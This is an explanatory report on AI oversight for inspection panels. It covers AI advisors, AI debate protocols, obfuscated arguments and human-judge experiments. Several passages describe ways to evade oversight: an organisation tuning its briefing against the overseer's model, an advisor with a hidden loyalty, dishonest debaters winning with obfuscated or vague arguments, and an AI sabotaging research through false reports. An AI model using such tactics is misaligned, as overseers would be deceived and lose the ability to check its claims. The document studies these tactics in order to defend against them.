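If the panel accepts a false statement, the project has a strong reason to hide the truth. The panel may find out from a whistleblower years later, after both the project's model and the panel's advisor have been replaced. If the advisor's warning leads the panel to reject a true statement, the project will protest, but a project that had lied would protest too. Later events may not show whether the statement was true either. An accident with the model could have a cause unrelated to the tests the panel was checking, and a year without accidents would not show that the model had passed them.

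Any feedback the panel gets is likely to be lopsided, because inspectors will tend to investigate the claims that the advisor flags and leave the others alone. They may learn how many of its warnings were false alarms, but not how many violations it missed. An advisor that flagged almost nothing could therefore build an excellent record. Checking a few unflagged claims at random would help correct this, as would mock inspections in which the organizers know the right answers.

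### Advisors that show evidence instead of verdicts

Overseers can choose what their advisor shows them even if they cannot learn how reliable it is. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had human raters and an AI fact-checker judge whether sentences written by an AI were accurate, a task close to an inspector's. The fact-checker got 87.7% of 1,918 sentences right on its own, compared with 75.1% for the average human rater. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it got 60.5% right, while majority votes of the human raters got 71.3% right.

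Jain and colleagues then gave people the fact-checker's help on these difficult sentences. People relied on it too much when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They did better when it displayed only search results and quotations, apparently because they still had to reach their own conclusion. Combining the AI's ratings for the easy sentences with these assisted human ratings for the difficult ones raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

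*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar problem with showing people an AI's answers. On questions where the AI had low confidence, participants who saw its two most likely answers gained 17.4 points of accuracy when the AI was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy did not clearly improve, and they adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

The inspection panel's advisor could therefore put the project's power readings next to its operation count and let the panel decide whether the two are consistent. This takes longer than reading a verdict, and it works only if someone on the panel can interpret the readings. The advisor would still choose which records to show, so it could mislead the panel by leaving some out.

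This benefit may not last either. As the raters in the Google DeepMind experiments gained practice, the search results and quotations stopped helping them, and help that included the AI's judgment made them less accurate. An inspectorate that finds an advisor useful in its first year would need to test it again in later years.

### An organization that prepares for the warden

In the experiments, nobody trained the manipulative AI to get past the advisor. A real organization might, particularly if the overseer used a commercially available model. The organization could revise its briefing until a copy of that model raised no objections. It could also put harmless oddities in its early answers to set off false alarms, so that the panel stopped reading the notes before the important question came up. The finding that weak wardens can protect people from stronger AI systems is little evidence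 that they can do so against opponents who have practiced against them. An overseer could make such practice harder by keeping its choice of model and instructions secret, or by changing them between inspections.

An advisor is also a persuader. When the warden led people away from an honest assistant's good advice, it used confident notes about the assistant's motives, and participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5. An advisor with a hidden loyalty to someone else could use this trust to mislead the panel without any help from the project.

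A panel that relies on one advisor has nobody to challenge the advisor's mistakes. It could add a second advisor from another developer and look more closely wherever the two disagree, but systems trained on similar data may make the same mistakes and accept the project's claim for the same bad reason. A debate would test the claim more reliably because one system would have to argue against it.

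## How does AI debate work, and why might the truth win?

Making an AI argue against the project's claim helps the panel only if false claims are harder to defend than true ones. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, built a game around that idea:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states its answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
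4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. Only the winner gets a reward, so neither system gains by helping the other.

The judge's instructions can simply be to choose the system that said the most useful true thing. Unlike in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, nobody assigns the sides, so both systems may give the same answer. An inspection would be more like a trial, because the project has already made its statement and the opposing debater, or challenger, has to attack it.

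Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a vacation. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of argument until they reach something the judge can settle, instead of listing everything relevant to the choice, such as beaches and weather. A debater who switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through loses. A debate can therefore stay short even when the full set of arguments is enormous. The judge only has to settle the point where the debate ends, just as an amateur who cannot evaluate a professional's moves in the board game Go can still count the score at the end.

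### Why lying should be harder

The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A liar has to support a false answer with further statements, some of which will also be false, and the opponent needs to expose only one of the false ones. Irving and colleagues treat this claim as a hypothesis to test for each kind of question and judge.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small test using images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple image classifier that saw only a few pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. With six pixels chosen at random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time.

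That result depended on making the liar name its false digit in advance. When the liar could win with any wrong digit, the honest debater's share of wins fell to 74.4%. An inspection panel should therefore get the project's claims in writing before the challenger speaks, and hold the project to them.

### What the mathematics shows

A more general argument comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how much time or memory they take to solve. A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Irving and colleagues model the human judge, who can do only a limited amount of work, as a polynomial-time program.

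Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. Anyone can verify a completed Sudoku, for example. NP is the class of problems for which a polynomial-time judge can check a solution that someone else supplies. Such a judge can therefore handle problems in NP with the help of one AI that presents a solution and the evidence for it.

A second AI extends the judge's reach. Suppose Alice makes a statement *x* about a question *q*, Bob replies with *y*, and the judge *H* accepts or rejects Alice's claim. Alice can be sure of winning if

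∃*x* ∀*y*: *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

which means that there is some statement *x* for which the judge accepts her claim whatever Bob replies. Every further turn adds another "there is" or "for all" to the formula. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate covers the whole class PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is working out which player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. Theorists generally believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

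This theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge always applies the rules correctly. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE.

A single AI can also let a judge check answers to problems beyond NP if the judge asks it cleverly chosen random questions. However, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that this result applies only to tasks with precise mathematical definitions, so it fails when the answer depends on human judgments that nobody can write down as a formula. Debate between two AI systems can still work in that case, which is a reason to prefer it to questioning the project's AI more skillfully.

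### From 1,024 log entries to one

Suppose the agreement caps a training run at 10,000 units of computing, and the project says it used 9,800. This total is the sum of 1,024 log entries, too many for the panel to check in two days. In a debate, the panel could proceed as follows:

1. The project's AI gives a subtotal for each half of the log, say 4,900 and 4,900, and the panel checks that they add up to 9,800.
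2. If the total is false, at least one subtotal must be false. The challenger names the half it disputes.
3. The project's AI divides that half in two and gives new subtotals, the panel checks the addition, and the challenger chooses again.

The disputed part shrinks from 1,024 entries to 512, then 256, and after ten rounds a single entry is left. The panel compares that entry with the power meter. If the entry is wrong, the challenger wins, and otherwise the project does. The panel has done ten additions and checked one entry. If only one of the 1,024 entries were false and the panel instead checked ten at random, it would have about a 1% chance of finding the false one. Debating a log of a million entries would take 20 rounds.

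The panel should first ask the challenger for its own estimate of the total. Otherwise the challenger could win by finding a harmless rounding error in a run that stayed well within the limit.

The method also needs good evidence. The challenger needs the underlying readings to know which half of the log is wrong. The panel needs a meter that the project could not have altered because, as Irving and colleagues note, nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if they never get to see it. Machines that the project left out of the log will not appear in any half of it, so the panel would have to check by other means whether the log is complete.

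Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, studied how little a judge needs to read. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, or yes-or-no facts, that the judge must inspect to reach the right verdict. In one of their protocols, a debater writes down the result of every step in a calculation, and the opponent points to one faulty step. For a calculation with *s* simple steps, the judge has to inspect at most

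log₂(*s*) + 3 bits.

The logarithm is the number of bits needed to identify the step the opponent chose. The other three bits are the result of that step and its two inputs. A calculation with 1,024 steps needs 13 bits, and one with a million steps needs about 23.

These numbers measure only reading, and a panel has to do much more than read. It may look up an entry in seconds but need a trip to a data center to confirm it. The result also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the opponent always finds any faulty step. It is an open question whether real debaters would need so little of the judge's time.

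### When nobody can find the flaw

The log is an easy case because the challenger can add up each half itself. In harder cases, the challenger may detect that a conclusion is wrong without being able to identify where the argument fails.

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported this problem in *Debate update*, which describes debates between people in front of human judges. The debaters argued about physics problems, such as the behavior of icebergs or of a train on a circular track. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, some debaters made vague statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. For AI debaters, the remedy is to save a copy of the system when it makes a statement and let the opponent question that copy later. The copy has no record of the later argument, so it cannot adapt its answer to it. An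 inspectorate could adopt this rule for the project's AI.

The researchers found no remedy for obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument is long and has a few wrong steps, but neither debater knows which ones. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. The judge hears almost the same exchange in both cases, and nearly every step the judge checks is true.

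A debater can make such an argument without knowing where its flaws are. They pick a supporting claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. They argue for that claim in the same way, and repeat the process many times. If their answer is wrong, they soon have a collection of plausible claims, several of them false, from which they can prove almost anything.

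Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but does not reveal its factors. A dishonest debater says that the number has no prime factor below some value *X* and none above *X*. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater cannot say which without finding a factor, which is extremely hard for numbers of this size.

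In an inspection, the project might claim that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon. Its AI could divide this into 1,000 narrower claims, each about one task. The challenger might have good reason to think the model is dangerous, perhaps because similar models were, but not know which task would show it. If only one claim is false and the panel checks ten at random, there is a 99% chance that the panel will find nothing wrong and the challenger will seem to be bluffing.

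Honest experts can also struggle to justify their answers to a layperson. In the physics debates, honest arguments were less than half written out at about 30 statements, and judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a single statement to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano think experts can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer without being able to break their reasons into steps a layperson could check. A challenger whose suspicion came from experience might therefore lose even though it was right.

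### Three ways to limit obfuscation

In the "doubly-efficient" debate that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, a debater must write out the entire argument in steps that a person could check. The opponent reads all of it and points to one bad step, and people judge only that step, so the number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is. The honest side needs little more computing power than it takes to solve the problem, even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

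People often disagree, so one version of the protocol uses probabilities. In a review of studies on caffeine and learning, the debater might estimate that 75% of people would find a serious flaw in one study. If the opponent disputes this, a group of people examine the study, and the debater wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%. The method is efficient only when small shifts in these judgments have little effect on the final answer.

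The requirement to write everything out is a serious limitation. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version of an argument that people can check may be too long for an AI to produce, even if the AI's own reasoning was short. A project could document every step behind its log total, but it would be much harder to do this for a claim about everything its model is unable to do.

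*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the argument short by changing who has to find the flaw. The prover, here the project's AI, divides its claim into a few smaller ones. The estimator, here the challenger, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then has to choose a claim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. They repeat these steps with that claim, and a person judges the last one.

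Suppose one of ten claims is false and nobody knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw among ten more claims in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point. The prover's reward depends on the size of the error, so it earns almost nothing by hiding a flaw that neither side can find.

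However, an estimator can also defeat a true claim by giving low probabilities to many of the smaller claims that support it. The prover therefore needs an argument that survives a few mistakes. The paper calls an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. The protocol rejects correct arguments that are too fragile, which is the safer error for a panel worried about dangerous models. It protects against false claims on average over many questions, not for every question. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects the definition of stability, after an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

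*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces this with a simpler protocol that works for each individual question. The challenger can win immediately by showing that the argument is too sensitive to single mistakes. Otherwise, it picks one of the smaller claims to dispute, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure.

In their example, a claim is true if most published papers support it, and a debater says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, the debater has wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as support. The challenger therefore has at least a one-in-four chance of finding one of these by picking at random from the papers the debater cited as support. If the debater had instead said that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, the challenger would win by pointing out that a single mistake could reverse the conclusion.

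The savings grow when debaters divide claims repeatedly. If they split a claim into 99 smaller ones in each of three rounds, the debate has 970,299 possible endpoints. With a one-in-four chance of success in each round, a debate exposes a false claim at least one time in 64, so about 190 debates would give a 95% chance of exposing it. Each debate ends with one human judgment, so each of the five inspectors would make about 38. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if people's answers are the only information it uses about how they judge.

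These results suggest that a project is easier to inspect when it declares well under the limit. Suppose no log entry can hide more than 10 units of computing, and the challenger does not know which entries are false. A project that declares 9,800 units could exceed a limit of 10,000 with 21 false entries, and a random check would have a 2% chance of finding one. A project that declares 6,000 would need at least 401 false entries, and a random check would have a 39% chance. Governments could therefore set the limit somewhat higher than they want projects to go, and demand much stronger evidence from any project that comes close to it.

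### Which conditions would an inspection break?

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes what would have to be true for debate to make an AI trustworthy. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use for a particular purpose. This one concerns an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. The company uses debate to train the AI to be honest.

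The case depends on four claims: the AI has learned to debate well, debating well requires mostly correct answers, continued training keeps the AI honest while it is in use, and the few remaining errors cannot cause a disaster. The researchers do not think current techniques are good enough to make this argument strong.

The table lists the conditions behind these claims. It also lists three that a company can largely create by training two copies of one model against each other: equal ability, shared evidence and opposed incentives.

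| Condition | Why debate training needs it | Does an inspection meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The debaters use their best arguments | A debater that holds back good objections never learns to use them | Unknown, since the panel did not train them |
| Obfuscated arguments do not win | Otherwise training can reward false answers | Probably for log totals, doubtful for claims about a model's abilities |
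| Debaters of equal ability | A much stronger debater may tell lies that the other cannot refute | **No**, if overseers can get only a weaker AI |
| Shared evidence | A debater cannot expose a lie about records it has not seen | **No**, unless the project opens its records to the challenger |
| Opposed incentives | Debaters that gain by cooperating may agree on a lie | **No**, if the challenger or its supplier has reason to favor the project |
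| A judge without systematic errors | Training would teach the AI to exploit a consistent bias | **No**, if the inspectors share a misconception |
| Low stakes | Further training can correct a few mistakes before they add up | **No**, since one wrong verdict could release a dangerous model |

An inspectorate can do something about most of these failures, for example by demanding access to records and choosing a challenger whose supplier has no business with the project. It can't lower the stakes, because the panel exists to make decisions where a mistake would be serious.

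The condition about the judge is stricter for an inspection than for training. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over many training debates, so they worry only about systematic ones. A panel that holds one debate can't average out its random errors. If a single inspector misjudges the last step 10% of the time, one verdict in ten will be wrong. A majority vote of five such inspectors would be wrong only about 1% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but voting would not correct a mistake they all shared.

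The safety case also excludes questions that involve value judgments, such as how much risk a parliamentary committee should accept.

### A training method used as a hearing

In the original proposal, debate is a way to train AI. After training, the system answers questions without a debate. The hope is that a system rewarded for winning many debates will learn that honest answers win. In the 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, the opponent remains after training, but there are no human judges. Users trust an answer unless the opponent points out a flaw.

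An inspection would use debate as a hearing between AI systems that are already trained, with people deciding the outcome. The project's AI may never have trained in debates where honesty won, so the panel cannot assume it has learned to be honest. The theory shows only that a capable, honest challenger has a winning strategy. Whether this challenger finds it depends on its skill and on the records it can see. The protocol of Li and colleagues suits a hearing better than prover-estimator debate in that the challenger's strategy does not depend on how the project's AI behaves, and the protocol's guarantee covers the single question in front of the panel.

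The panel could also do things that a judge cannot do during training, such as pausing the debate to fetch a meter reading, or penalizing the project for a false statement even if the challenger lost on the main question. Searching the log needs no special training, since any system that can add and read the meters can act as the challenger.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that most earlier theory assumes the debaters already know how the judge decides. In practice, debaters have to learn this from verdicts, and the paper proves that a few wrong verdicts can be very harmful to this learning. In some cases, a system that would make *d* mistakes with a perfect judge makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to *d* × *k* when the judge is wrong *k* times.

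A wrong verdict in a hearing spoils that inspection but doesn't change how the debaters argue in later ones, unless a developer trains its systems on the record. An inspectorate that published its full transcripts and verdicts would give organizations the material for that training.

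## Do human judges decide more accurately after an AI debate?

People often judge factual questions more accurately after a debate than after hearing only one side, but the gain varies widely. Judges were right more than 80% of the time in the most successful experiments and 57.6% of the time in the newest large one, which is not far above guessing. Much of the difference seems to depend on what evidence the debaters could show the judge.

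### Early experiments hid a story from the judge

To test debate, researchers need questions that are too hard for the judge but have known answers. Many have used reading comprehension questions about a story that the judge is not allowed to read. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, explains the reasoning. The stories are 5,000 to 8,000 words long. Someone who has read the story plays the expert, and the judge plays the overseer. If debate works, the judge should be almost as accurate as someone who has read the story.

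Alicia Parrish and colleagues reported the first attempts in two 2022 papers, *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* and *Two-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions*. In both experiments, people wrote arguments for a right and a wrong answer. According to Carro and colleagues, these short debates did not improve accuracy when judges lacked full access to the text.

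*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reported more success a year later. The researchers hired about half of New York University's debate team to argue over such stories. The debaters could show the judge passages from the story that were guaranteed to be genuine. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. The researchers estimated that the best achievable accuracy was 92.5%.

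Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. Consultants argued for the wrong answer about half of the time, so the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges were right about 88% of the time when the consultant was honest. Judges were therefore slightly less accurate after a debate than after hearing an honest consultant, but much more accurate than after hearing a dishonest one.

When AI systems replaced the students, judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after a consultancy, so debate no longer had a detectable advantage. The AI debaters quoted the story less than half as densely as the students did, and 35% of the material they quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for the students.

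*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) showed that stronger AI debaters could match the students. Human judges in that experiment reached up to 88% accuracy, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They again did better after debates than after consultancies.

### How much of the gain comes from the hidden story?

Suppose the question is whether a character in the story stole some money. One debater quotes a passage in which she hides a purse, and the other quotes a passage in which the owner gives it to her. The judge sees both passages, whereas a consultant arguing that she stole the money would have quoted only the first. Part of debate's advantage in these experiments may therefore come from the additional evidence, and that part would exist even if the debaters never answered each other's arguments.

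This explanation fits the weak results of the AI debaters in 2023, who quoted so little, and the finding that judges in consultancies mostly went wrong by failing to extract the key evidence. A judge who knows nothing about a story also has no mistaken belief to give up. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to change a judge's mind.

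Parrish and colleagues found no gain even with hidden evidence, so debaters also need the time and skill to find the right passages and explain them.

An inspection would not fully match these experiments even if the challenger could search the project's records. A log entry can be false even when it really comes from the project's system, whereas a sentence quoted from a story is enough to establish what happened in that story.

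### Judges who already have an opinion

Overseers usually have beliefs about a question before they judge it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* screened 650 people and recruited 68 as judges, 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics. They assessed specific claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. People on either side can misjudge such claims. For example, someone who believes strongly in masks might wrongly reject this one.

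Two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, argued for three rounds over whether a claim was true, and the judge could question both. The debaters again had evidence that the judge lacked, because the researchers gave them reference sources to cite, but this evidence was less decisive than a quotation from a hidden story. The judges completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies, which took about 11 minutes each.

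| Judges | Procedure | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| All | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Skeptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Skeptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points among both mainstream judges and skeptics. Its advantage over consultancy was much larger among mainstream judges (15.2 points) than among skeptics (4.7 points, which could be due to chance), but only because consultancy made the mainstream judges less accurate.

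For an inspector, the most important case is one where the organization's AI tries to overturn a sound first judgment. Judges who started with the right answer gave it up 51% of the time when the consultant argued against it. In debates, they gave it up 12% to 20% of the time, depending on their initial confidence.

Having a second debater argue the other side protects judges who start with the right answer, but it also makes mistaken judges harder to correct. When a truthful consultant disagreed with a judge who had started with the wrong answer, the judge switched to the right one 75% of the time. After a debate, a third of the judges who had been confidently wrong switched, as did about 62% of those who had been wrong but unsure. An overseer who knew that an advisor was honest would do better to listen to that advisor than to hold a debate, but debate is useful because overseers seldom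 know this.

Debate also gave judges a better sense of how sure they should be than consultancy did. Their Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between a stated probability and the truth, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies (lower is better). Judges were overconfident in both cases, most of all when they were more than 80% sure.

The NeurIPS conference version of the study, also titled *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, adds claims about climate change. Debate outperformed consultancy by 4% to 10% across the two subjects. The evidence is somewhat weaker than the number of sessions suggests, because each judge completed several and one person's judgments tend to be similar.

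### What if the AI is usually right?

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) compared debate with open consultancy, a harder baseline to beat than a consultant that is wrong half of the time. In open consultancy, the AI gives its own best answer, so a judge who always agrees with it is as accurate as the AI.

In the study, 192 people each answered four difficult questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants chatted with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, before giving a final answer. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right. Its own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Half of the participants first read one AI-written argument for each possible answer, in effect a single-turn debate.

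Participants who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who only chatted. The difference was too small to rule out chance. The AI alone was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done at least as well by agreeing with it.

When the AI was wrong, though, people who had read both sides' arguments were clearly more accurate than those who had not. This case matters most for oversight, but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, so it needs repeating. Reading both arguments also made people lean less toward the AI's answer in general, including when it was right, and the probabilities they gave were less accurate overall.

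Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the AI had answered wrongly, and only 72 (about 38%) got it right. In 20 of those 72 conversations, the AI switched to supporting the right answer. In another 40, participants drew contradictory statements out of the AI, pieced together the answer from several questions, or did both. Asking the same thing in different ways can therefore expose an error.

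In the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues give more weight to a second experiment, which did not involve debate. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Half of the freelancers also received a list of AI-written questions to guide their research. This group was right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the other group. Specialists looked at the questions the AI had answered wrongly and thought that only 39% of its research suggestions would have helped a layperson find the mistake.

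Participants who did their own research became more confident in the AI's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the AI, so they concluded it must be right. Inspectors who search for two days without finding a violation could just as easily conclude that there is none, though they may have looked in the wrong place.

Recchia and colleagues also argue that judges may be biased before a debate begins if they know which answer the AI under scrutiny prefers. An inspection could not avoid this, since everyone involved knows the project claims to have complied. Open consultancy is the more realistic comparison for an overseer of mostly honest organizations, and the researchers knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with any other oversight method, including debate, than with open consultancy by a leading AI model.

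### Debate about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues removed the hidden evidence and used a much stronger AI. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, debated 100 pairs of statements about scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as quantum computers, lab-grown embryo models and black holes. Each of the 507 participants took part in only one session.

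One pair of statements concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The first debater said that the United States had held back an existing market by banning such flights, since Concorde had entered commercial service in 1976. The second replied that a government cannot ban something that does not functionally exist. A judge who has never heard of Concorde can only weigh one AI's claim against the other's. The rules forbade participants to look anything up, but an inspector who could do so would settle the point in a minute.

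Of the 92 judges who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, 38 (41.3%) were right beforehand and 53 (57.6%) were right afterward. Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched from right to wrong.

The judges abandoned right and wrong answers at different rates. If the debate had merely confused them into guessing, they would have abandoned both about equally often. The rise in their accuracy alone does not rule out guessing, because they started below 50% and guessing would also have raised it.

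| Procedure | Gave up a wrong answer | Gave up a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 judges (35%) | 4 of 38 judges (11%) |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 judges (41%) | 18 of 41 judges (44%) |

Consultants changed more minds than debaters did, but toward the wrong answer as often as toward the right one. They also raised judges' average confidence more, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with 58 to 68 after a debate. Yet judges' accuracy fell slightly after a consultancy. A panel that feels much more certain after a good briefing from the project should not take that feeling as a sign that it is right.

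Most of the improvement came from judges who started with a false belief about the general topic, for instance that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Their accuracy on the specific question rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, while that of judges with a true general belief rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. With fewer than 50 people in each group, neither change is statistically reliable by itself.

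The researchers also tested whether a debate teaches people about the wider topic. Another 89 participants read a debate on one question and answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, about the same as those who answered the question under debate, but this result too could have been due to chance. An inspection panel should probably hold a separate debate on each important claim.

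### Voting helped, but discussion did not

An inspection panel has several members, so Carro and colleagues also looked at ways of combining judgments. They formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate and calculated how each group would have voted. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to the votes of confident judges, accuracy was 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% after it. The latter was the study's best result for human judges, but only two more groups were right than under a simple majority vote.

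These group results were calculated afterward, since the members of a group had never met. They are about what probability theory predicts. If each judge is right 57.6% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right about 61% of the time and a majority of five about 64%. It would take roughly 115 judges to reach 95%.

Shared beliefs limited the gain from voting. After the debate, the weighted vote was right 86.1% of the time in groups where most members had started with a true belief about the general topic, and 44.4% of the time where most had started with a false one. An inspectorate could therefore gain more by choosing panel members with different backgrounds than by enlarging the panel.

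Other participants read a debate and then joined a text chat of two to four judges, which a coordinator closed after three to ten minutes. Accuracy was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after the chat. Very few people changed their answers, and about as many switched to the right answer as to the wrong one. Average confidence nevertheless rose from 66 to 71. In another version, one person discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite statements. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance.

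Ten minutes of chat between strangers is a poor model of an inspection, where panel members may know different things and can divide up the work. Still, discussion raised confidence without improving accuracy, so a panel that wants to use confidence as a guide to accuracy should record it before its members talk. Each member could write down a verdict and a confidence rating right after the debate.

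Judges who gave higher confidence ratings were right more often. Judges who had read a debate, including those who later took part in a group chat, were right 61.3% of the time overall. Those who rated their confidence at 75 or more were right 74.0% of the time, and those at 85 or more were right 75.0% of the time. But only 27.6% of judges were that confident, so a panel that acted only on very confident judgments would leave most questions undecided.

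Some people may also be better judges than others. In the experiment with student debaters, the two best judges made no mistakes in a combined 36 debates, and each judge in the better half was right at least 90% of the time. Some judges in a small group can score well by chance, so an inspectorate would have to retest its candidates on new debates before relying on their skill.

### AI judges gained less from the same debates

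Human judges are slow and expensive, so an overseer with hundreds of claims to settle might want AI systems to judge most of the debates. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 decisions from AI judges and found that reading debates did not consistently improve accuracy. Most of these models already knew a lot about the topics. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be chance, and Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

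To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers instructed some AI judges to hold a true or false view of the general topic. Debate raised GPT-4o's accuracy by about 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by about 10, but it mostly pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further toward its assigned view. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when that view was true and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. The researchers told the models to answer from the assigned point of view but also to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough, so some of these results may reflect confusion about the instructions.

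In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, by contrast, AI judges did well. After debates about COVID-19 claims, AI judges that imitated the background and beliefs of particular human participants were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the humans.

A further problem with panels of AI judges was that those in the minority often gave in to the majority, and did so more often when they were right. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, gave a slim majority either the true or the false belief, and let them discuss the debate. In panels of three, 25.8% of minority judges with the true belief abandoned a correct answer, while 17.7% of those with the false belief adopted one. Forcing the panel to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

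The pattern reversed when the panels mixed models from different developers and gave each judge a different personal background. In mixed panels of seven, 27.8% of minority judges who were wrong switched to the right answer, while 11.1% of minority judges who were right switched away from it. Discussion raised these panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The study does not show whether the different models or the different backgrounds were responsible.

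The false belief may have prevailed in the uniform panels because the instructions instilled it more strongly than the true one. The human groups showed no such pattern. The result is best read as a warning about juries made of copies of one AI, since seven votes from such a jury could amount to little more than a single opinion.

### Why did some studies find gains and others none?

The experiments differ in so many ways that their accuracy figures are not directly comparable. The table shows the main differences.

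| Study | Debaters | Evidence available to the debaters | Accuracy after debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues (two experiments) | People, one or two turns | A story the judge had not fully read | No gain | Same questions without arguments |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | Student debaters | Genuine quotations from a hidden story | 84% | 74% after consultancy |
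| Same study | AI | Same, but they quoted little | 78% | 80% after consultancy |
| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* | Stronger AI | Quotations from a hidden story | Up to 88% | 50% by guessing |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (COVID-19) | AI, three rounds | Reference sources | 70.1% | 60.0% after consultancy |
| Recchia and colleagues | AI, one turn | The model's own knowledge | 73% | 69% after chat alone, 75% for the AI alone |
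| Carro and colleagues | AI, three rounds | The model's own knowledge | 57.6% | 48.75% after consultancy |

Accuracy was highest where the debaters could show the judge passages that were certain to be genuine. It was lower where they cited outside sources, and lower still in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, where the judge had only the debaters' assertions. The 73% found by Recchia and colleagues does not fit this order because their AI was right three-quarters of the time and people mostly agreed with it. The order may have other causes, such as question difficulty or the judges' initial beliefs. No experiment in the table gave some human judges authentic evidence and others only assertions while keeping everything else the same.

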